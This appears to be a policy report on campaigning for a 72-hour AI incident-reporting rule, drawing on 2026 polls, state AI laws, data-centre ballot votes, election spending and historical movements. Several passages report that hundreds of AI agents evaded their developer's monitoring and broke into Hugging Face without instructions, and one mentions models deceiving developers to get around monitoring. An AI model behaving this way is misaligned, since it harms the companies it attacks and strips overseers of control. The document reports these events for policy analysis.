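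The simplest explanation is that many voters hadn't heard of the breach, as Engagious found in its groups. The October poll included 3,526 registered voters and had a margin of error of two points, so a comparison with a similar poll can miss changes smaller than about three points. If a third of voters had heard a clear account of the breach, and it raised their agreement by eight points, the national figure would rise by less than three.

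Americans did hear other AI news: in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But those reports were mostly warnings from executives, the kind of message that had failed with conservatives in the dial groups.

People may also have heard of the breach but drawn a different conclusion from it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Nobody asked the same questions before July, so the gap may predate the breach. Still, people might reasonably treat a break-in as a story about computer security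 unless somebody explained the connection to extinction risk.

Asking whether AI "could" endanger humanity is a poor way to detect change, because someone who agreed in 2025 can only agree again in 2026, even if she is now much more worried. Answers did change on questions that leave more room for it. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues nearly doubled between August and October in Navigator's surveys. YouGov titled its September results *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In that poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have kept some of his supporters from agreeing with them.

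The figure could also have fallen and then risen in the 14 months between the two Reuters/Ipsos polls. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a better baseline for a different question, whether the government has done too little to regulate AI. In its survey, which ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure, 68% said it had, up from 65% in the spring. A later survey would have to show a faster rise to suggest that the disclosure increased that share.

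One experiment could test both the main explanation and Engagious's finding. The campaign would randomly assign people to read about the breach, about executives' warnings or about something unrelated, then ask everyone the Reuters/Ipsos question. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,480 people per group, or $11,100 in total at the recruitment price used earlier. Separate answers for conservatives and liberals would cost twice as much. If people who read about the breach agree more often, lack of awareness becomes a much better explanation for the flat poll. If they don't, a national advertising campaign about Hugging Face would probably be a waste.

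### The first days

Most of the work has to happen before the incident. The campaign for the 72-hour rule should already have a bill that a legislator is willing to introduce, a page explaining it, two technical experts who have agreed to take calls, and a list of supporters in the right districts.

When news of an incident breaks, a campaign should first verify it. It should record what the affected company, the developer and independent investigators have each confirmed, and keep that separate from speculation on social media. If nobody has established that an AI system acted on its own, the campaign should say so or wait. Waiting a day does little harm. OpenAI named its agents as the likely attackers five days after the break-in at Hugging Face became public.

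What the campaign could honestly say about the breach changed as follows:

| Date in 2026 | New information | A statement it supported |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | "We don't know yet whether this has anything to do with our work." |
| 21 July | OpenAI said its own agents were probably responsible | "AI agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack." |
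| 26 August | METR counted about 700 agents in the attack | "Hundreds of agents joined in before people stopped them." |
| 16 September | International Business Times reported earlier warning signs | "There were signs two months before, and no law required anyone to report them." |

Next, the campaign has to explain the link to the larger risk, because most people won't make it themselves. Two sentences can be enough: "These agents did something their makers never intended, and it took days to find out who was behind it. Companies are now building agents that will be much better at this and much harder to stop." A speaker should be ready to defend the two sentences separately, because the first describes what happened and the second is a forecast.

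In the same statement, the spokesperson should also explain what the event doesn't show. After the Hugging Face breach, that meant saying that people had contained the agents, nobody was hurt, and better isolation might have prevented the breach. Journalists will find this out anyway, and a spokesperson who says it first seems more trustworthy. The spokesperson can then add that a safety system is weak if it depends on nobody making a mistake.

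Finally, the campaign should name the remedy it has prepared and check that it fits the event. A 72-hour rule probably would not have exposed this breach sooner. If the clock starts when a developer discovers that its agents have evaded its monitoring, OpenAI would have had until 23 July, and it went public on 21 July. The warning signs from two months earlier are a better argument for the rule. Had it covered them, a regulator might have heard about unauthorised behaviour in May and asked what OpenAI was doing about it. Whether it would have covered them depends on how the bill defines "evades", so the lawyer drafting that clause should test the definition against the incident before the spokesperson cites it.

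### When a claim goes further than the event

Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out nine months after Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans, and its poster showed a hurricane rising from factory chimneys. When the British government sent the film to schools, a school governor in Kent sued. In October 2007 the judge found the film broadly accurate and let schools show it, but he listed nine "errors", including blaming Katrina on global warming without enough evidence. Newspapers around the world reported the errors, and sceptics quoted them for years. After the 2005 season, the US mainland went almost twelve years without a major hurricane making landfall. This was very little evidence about the climate, but it made the poster easy to mock.

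A campaign about AI could have made the same mistake in July 2026 with a press release that began "A superintelligent AI has escaped human control without warning." The model wasn't superintelligent, people regained control, and investigators later found there had been warnings. Within ten days an opponent could have cited Constantin's report that the attack was noisy and stoppable. A reader who saw both would probably conclude that the whole affair was hype, and miss that hundreds of agents had attacked a company without instructions.

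Even a careful campaign will get some details wrong in the first week. It should correct them in the same places it published them, before somebody else does. In this case, a group that had written about a single "rogue agent" in July would have had to tell its followers in August that there were about 700.

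## Turning public concern into votes and laws

Even if the campaign for the 72-hour rule reaches the public, and a third of voters in a committee member's district put AI among their top five issues, that won't produce a law by itself. Voters need a specific demand, because a legislator can answer "do something about AI" by holding a hearing. An organised group has to stay in touch with those voters, remind them before the vote and tell them afterwards what their representative did. Some decision-maker must have something to gain by agreeing or to lose by refusing. A bill also has to be ready, because public attention rarely lasts long enough to draft one.

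The US Senate paid attention to AI in 2023, but most of these conditions were missing. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine private "AI Insight Forums" where technology executives and others spoke to senators. The forums led to a report that mostly recommended funding, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). Bills on deceptive election content and high-risk AI systems stalled despite support in both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame the secrecy, which kept the press and the public from learning much about the proposals. They had asked Schumer for open hearings at the time, so they are defending a position they already held, and Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations. But a senator could let those bills fail without many voters noticing, as Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict.

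### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, wrote a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", urging the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Earlier campaigns had often opposed a single weapon, which drew them into technical arguments and meant asking the United States to give something up alone. Forsberg predicted that a freeze on both sides "would attract overwhelming popular support", according to *Freeze AI!*, an excerpt in The Nation from a book that advocates a similar movement against AI.

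Activists first tested support for a nuclear weapons freeze locally. In November 1980 they put it on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts, and 59% voted for it in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. In June 1982 an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York. That autumn ten states and dozens of cities and counties voted on the freeze. About a third of the American electorate could take part, and the freeze won in nine of the ten states. Its supporters included Catholic bishops, labour unions and retired admirals.

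Congress was much harder to win over. The House rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982, by 204 votes to 202. Democrats gained seats that November, and in May 1983 the House passed a weakened version by 278 to 149. The resolution didn't bind the president. Later that month the House voted to fund the MX missile, one of the weapons a freeze would have stopped. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

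The freeze never became law, and neither superpower froze its arsenal, but the movement may still have influenced the arms talks. Reagan's government opened negotiations on long-range weapons in June 1982, and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (1998) argues that public pressure helped persuade it to do so. The 1987 treaty eliminated missiles instead of freezing them, but it came seven years after Forsberg's call and depended on a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. As with *The Day After*, nobody can say how much the movement contributed to Reagan's change of tone.

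The nuclear freeze campaign's broad demand won support from people who disagreed about almost everything else, but it let politicians support the freeze with little political risk. A representative could vote for both the freeze resolution and the MX missile within a month and please both sides. A campaign about AI should therefore decide in advance which binding vote it will judge legislators by.

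In early December 2026 a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the freeze, for a halt to all frontier AI development, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The group's website sums up its demands as "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". The first step in Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* is to turn anger over electricity bills, layoffs and children's safety into a mass movement. Partner organisations would then agree on a federal agenda in 2027, put it to every candidate in 2028, and get binding rules enacted by January 2030.

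It is sensible to wait for a president who might sign such a law. However, Forsberg settled on her demand before building a movement, while Irreplaceable proposes recruiting people first and agreeing on the details later. Someone who joined because of her electricity bill may not care much about a halt to frontier AI. The plan also offers little to people who think the worst could happen before 2030.

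Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week and named no donors on its public pages, and that one sceptic called it astroturfing, meaning a paid campaign that poses as a popular movement. Paying organisers is normal, and the health reform coalition of 2009 did it too. Leaving donors unnamed is harder to defend for a group that objects to a few rich people making decisions for everyone.

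### Three AI issues on one timeline

The table compares how long three AI issues took to get from wide coverage to a binding rule in an American state or town.

| Issue | Wide coverage began | Binding rule | Months to adoption | Months until in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and children | October 2024: Megan Garcia sues Character.AI | October 2025: California adopts SB 243 | 12 | 15 |
| Data centres | June 2024: xAI announces its Memphis site | August 2025: St. Charles, Missouri, adopts a one-year moratorium | 14 | 14 |
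| Data centres | June 2024 | November 2026: voters approve local limits | 29 | Varies |
| Frontier models | March 2023: the pause letter | September 2025: California adopts SB 53 | 30 | 34 |
| Frontier models | March 2023 | December 2025: New York adopts the RAISE Act | 33 | 46 |

The gaps depend on the starting dates, which are a matter of judgement. Some towns, for instance, had restricted data centres before the AI boom. The table also leaves out President Biden's 2023 executive order, which came sooner but didn't last. Three issues can only suggest a pattern, but in these cases lawmakers responded faster when they could see who was suffering.

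SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them regularly that it isn't human. Families can sue over violations. Public pressure mattered a lot, since bereaved parents testified and the chatbot deaths were in the news while the legislature considered the bill. But Senator Steve Padilla had introduced it in January 2025, seven months before the Raine family sued OpenAI, so the bill was already in progress when attention peaked. New York had put a similar, narrower duty into its state budget that May.

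Insiders still influenced what was in SB 243. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support after late changes that it thought weakened the bill. Governor Newsom signed it and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors. Parents could make it politically risky to do nothing, but they couldn't choose between the two bills.

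SB 53 owes much more to advocacy by the policy community. Its main ideas came from the expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed it. The RAISE Act followed a similar route, with more conflict. Assemblyman Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act, says in his article *Alex Bores* that it passed despite "furious pushback from the industry" and a clash with Governor Kathy Hochul's office. He was running for Congress on that record at the time. Hochul signed the law only after its sponsors agreed to changes that brought it close to California's.

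Both laws contain something like the campaign's 72-hour rule. SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline from January 2027. The campaign's speakers therefore can't claim that no American law requires such reports, but they can say that the state laws are narrow, that it's unclear whether they would cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face, and that Congress could still override them.

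### What the data-centre votes decided

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and backed limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Other trackers give slightly different counts. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives and that 77% of votes favoured limits. It also cites a campaign group's claim that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

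Data centres met all four conditions for turning concern into law. The demand was short enough to fit on a ballot paper, neighbours had already organised, and town councillors could lose their seats. Citizens could also write the measure themselves, without needing a legislator to introduce it. The newsletter Gradient Flow adds that a data centre gives AI a physical form. One complex in Port Washington, Wisconsin, takes 1 minute 42 seconds to drive past at 70 miles per hour, so it is about two miles long.

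The measures are more modest than the headlines suggest. Many only cap a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or pause approvals for a limited period such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that Kansas had some of the strictest measures, including a ten-year ban, which only another public vote can lift, on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

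*The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article by Slade, Stockton and colleagues for an outlet that campaigns on the issue, reports that only 265,967 people voted on local data center moratoriums, about a quarter of 1% of the turnout in a recent midterm. These people lived in towns that already faced a dispute. The effect on construction is small so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed three developments totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. Developers can also move to a town without a ban.

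The votes therefore show that people will act on AI when the issue is a data center. They provide little evidence about whether the same people would act on the risk of losing control of AI, which isn't decided at a zoning hearing.

### Election money and win rates

Two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, fought over AI in the midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic. The business news site NDTV Profit published these totals two days after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided:

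| Network | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 (59%) |

These win rates are almost no evidence of which side persuaded more voters. A super PAC that backs 40 candidates who are certain to win and 8 in close races can report an 83% win rate even if all 8 lose. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Five days before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

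In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) concludes that most of the money the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent on competitive races backed losing candidates. A spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92%. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races (56%).

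The Democratic wave also distorts the results. Democrats won in states that had been safely Republican, so a network's record depended heavily on which party's candidates it had picked. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname may have helped Andrews, since Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years earlier, but Republicans also lost in other states that had been safe for them.

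Campaigners on the other side overclaim in the same way. Slade and colleagues report that at least 47 candidates who wanted a federal moratorium on data centres won seats in Congress, and that 17 of them took a seat from the other party. They don't say how many such candidates lost. To learn whether supporting a moratorium helped these candidates win, someone would have to compare them with Democrats in similar districts who didn't support one.

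The exit polls show that voters dislike AI, but they don't show that it decided many votes. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good. More than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote, but the question didn't separate the two. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance in a survey by the Democratic pollster David Shor's firm, reported in June. Thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports that it had risen to 22nd by the autumn, about level with crime.

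Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, usefully separates AI's role in the campaign from the ballot questions and voters' decisions, and both from the effect of the results on policy. AI money decided few contests, and local voters wanted limits on data centres, but the effect on federal law is still open, partly because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". For blocking bills, friendly members in safe seats may be more useful than a victory in South Carolina.

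But campaign spending doesn't reliably win a politician's support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

Alex Bores came second in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in June 2026. Leading the Future's founders had said they wanted to "make an example" of him, and the network spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and other safety groups brought the total in his favor to $19 million.

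The details of Bores's loss don't support the conclusion a nervous legislator might draw, that writing an AI safety law ends careers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, was already expected to beat Bores and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher also promised to pursue the same AI rules, so voters could prefer him without rejecting Bores's law. Bores also had more AI money behind him than against him.

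The attack may have hurt the network that paid for it. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. In November, Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House, as did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Public First helped both. Bores had warned that his defeat would frighten other politicians away from the subject, but dozens of Democrats won on platforms hostile to the technology industry.

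### Laws that leave power where it is

Public pressure can produce a law against a harm that people see without reducing the power of the largest companies. For example, President Trump's order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, but his adviser David Sacks said the administration would spare laws on children's online safety (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An administration that opposes limits on AI developers could accept these laws, probably because they place little burden on developers and would be unpopular to attack.

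The permitting bill that Congress passed after the election follows the same pattern. The House approved it on 1 December by 249 votes to 176 and sent it to Trump, who was expected to sign it. Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026) reports that it directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for more of the grid they need, which addresses the complaint about electricity bills. It also shortens environmental reviews and the time for legal challenges, so companies may be able to build faster. Senator Ed Markey called it a "greased-up slip n’ slide" for data-centre permits, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). Most of the members who passed it were elected in 2024 or earlier, so the vote doesn't show how the new Congress will respond to voters.

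Local limits, such as the 25-megawatt cap that some people voted for to rein in Big Tech, could strengthen the largest companies instead. The National Law Review tells owners of existing data centres that they now face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. If computing power stays scarce, companies that already have it gain an advantage over newcomers.

SB 53 is a small exception to this pattern because it set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that universities and smaller developers could use. Planning a cluster is much cheaper than building one that could compete with Microsoft. None of the state laws in the timeline limits how much AI capacity a company may own or what a government may do with it.

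A campaign on concentration of power can judge a bill by asking who would no longer be able to do something they can do now. SB 243 stops companies from running companion chatbots without a plan for suicidal users. That rule is worth having, but it doesn't affect the companies' control of computing power.

### When one party owns the issue

Opposition to AI companies crosses party lines among voters, and until recently it did in Congress as well. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a broad ban on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has insisted that his state will keep regulating AI whatever Trump orders. In September, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally wanted heavier rules than Republicans, but that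 each party's members disagreed among themselves.

The midterms gave Democrats a reason to claim the issue. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats ran against the tech industry in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania and won. If AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, Republican voters may turn against it because Democrats support it, as happened with carbon caps.

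The campaign's tone matters because a bill will need Republican votes. Even in the new Congress, it needs four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives, if every member votes. A message that wins Democrats another ten House seats but loses those senators' support for the bill would leave the campaign worse off.

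In November, the Democratic group Tomorrow Together announced research that will face this trade-off. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that the group will initially spend $1.1 million on how to talk to voters about AI, after spending $6.5 million on candidates in the midterms. It has not announced any results. At $2.50 per participant, $1.1 million would pay for about 440,000 people, or 11 groups large enough to detect a one-point difference. Few AI campaigns could afford research on that scale.

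The group's founders openly want Democrats to benefit. One of them, Karthik Ganapathy, said of the Republicans' position on AI, "I'd rather be us than them." Shor, speaking at the same conference, called AI a rare issue on which voters of both parties embrace regulation. Research that looks for the best Democratic message could destroy the agreement Shor describes. Such research would help a campaign for the 72-hour rule more if it reported Republicans' answers separately and tested each message with and without a partisan speaker.

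Supporters of AI safeguards are spending money too. Public First Action announced a $15 million project in July to win support for safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. The midterm results might help the project, because Republican strategists told Miller and colleagues that the party's message about beating China had failed with voters.

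### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside because of a threat from a man who had been active in the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco house, but nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texan. They say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and carried a document about the danger of human extinction from AI. A few days before that attack, someone fired about a dozen shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. The shooter left a note that read "No Data Centers".

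A handful of cases can't show whether warnings about extinction make violence more likely, and the Indianapolis note concerned a different grievance. But a person who believes that a few named executives are about to kill his family, and that nothing lawful can stop them, might feel justified in attacking them. Campaigns can weaken that reasoning by pointing out that attacking one executive wouldn't stop the other companies, whereas a law would apply to all of them. An advert that asks viewers to call their representative also gives frightened people something lawful to do.

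Violence would probably damage the cause as well. Omar Wasow (2020) compared American counties near different kinds of civil rights protest in the 1960s. He estimated that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points in 1968, while nonviolent ones helped the Democrats. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found in experiments that people liked a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. But a small movement could not rely on this effect, because its opponents would present any attack as typical of it. The experiments also measured support for groups rather than for laws.

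Most hostility towards the industry stops well short of violence. On election night a user on X proposed "televised trials" of technology executives, and Markey replied with a joke about how many subpoenas Democrats would print. The campaign should criticise what companies do, never publish anyone's address, and remove supporters who talk about hurting people. If an attack happens, the campaign should condemn it the same day, without adding that the attacker had a point.

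### Congress since the election

By early December, Congress had not agreed on the main ideas for an AI law, according to the Associated Press. The leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent testing of frontier models, mandatory incident reports, and a "kill switch" that would let some companies stop their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Members still disagree about whether federal rules should override state laws.

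More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, Lau and colleagues report. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions, so it is an obvious group to approach about the 72-hour rule. House leaders of both parties also support adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. The immediate cause of their support was a scandal over the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese agent, which had little to do with any campaign about AI risk.

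The FRONTIER Act is the most promising bill for enacting the rule, since Representative Lori Trahan's rewrite would expand incident reporting. Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Their June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in return for federal audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Safety advocates should prefer Trahan's new version because it would let stricter state laws stand, but finding four Republican senators to support it will be harder without Obernolte.

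Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the White House's framework of March 2026. In it, the White House asks Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate people about AI. Following the framework is probably the easiest way to get a bill signed, but nothing on that list requires a developer to report an agent that evades its monitoring. If a bill based on the framework starts to move, the campaign will have to decide whether to support it in exchange for a reporting clause or oppose it for leaving the clause out. The campaign should agree on its answer with supporters beforehand, since a bill can change overnight.
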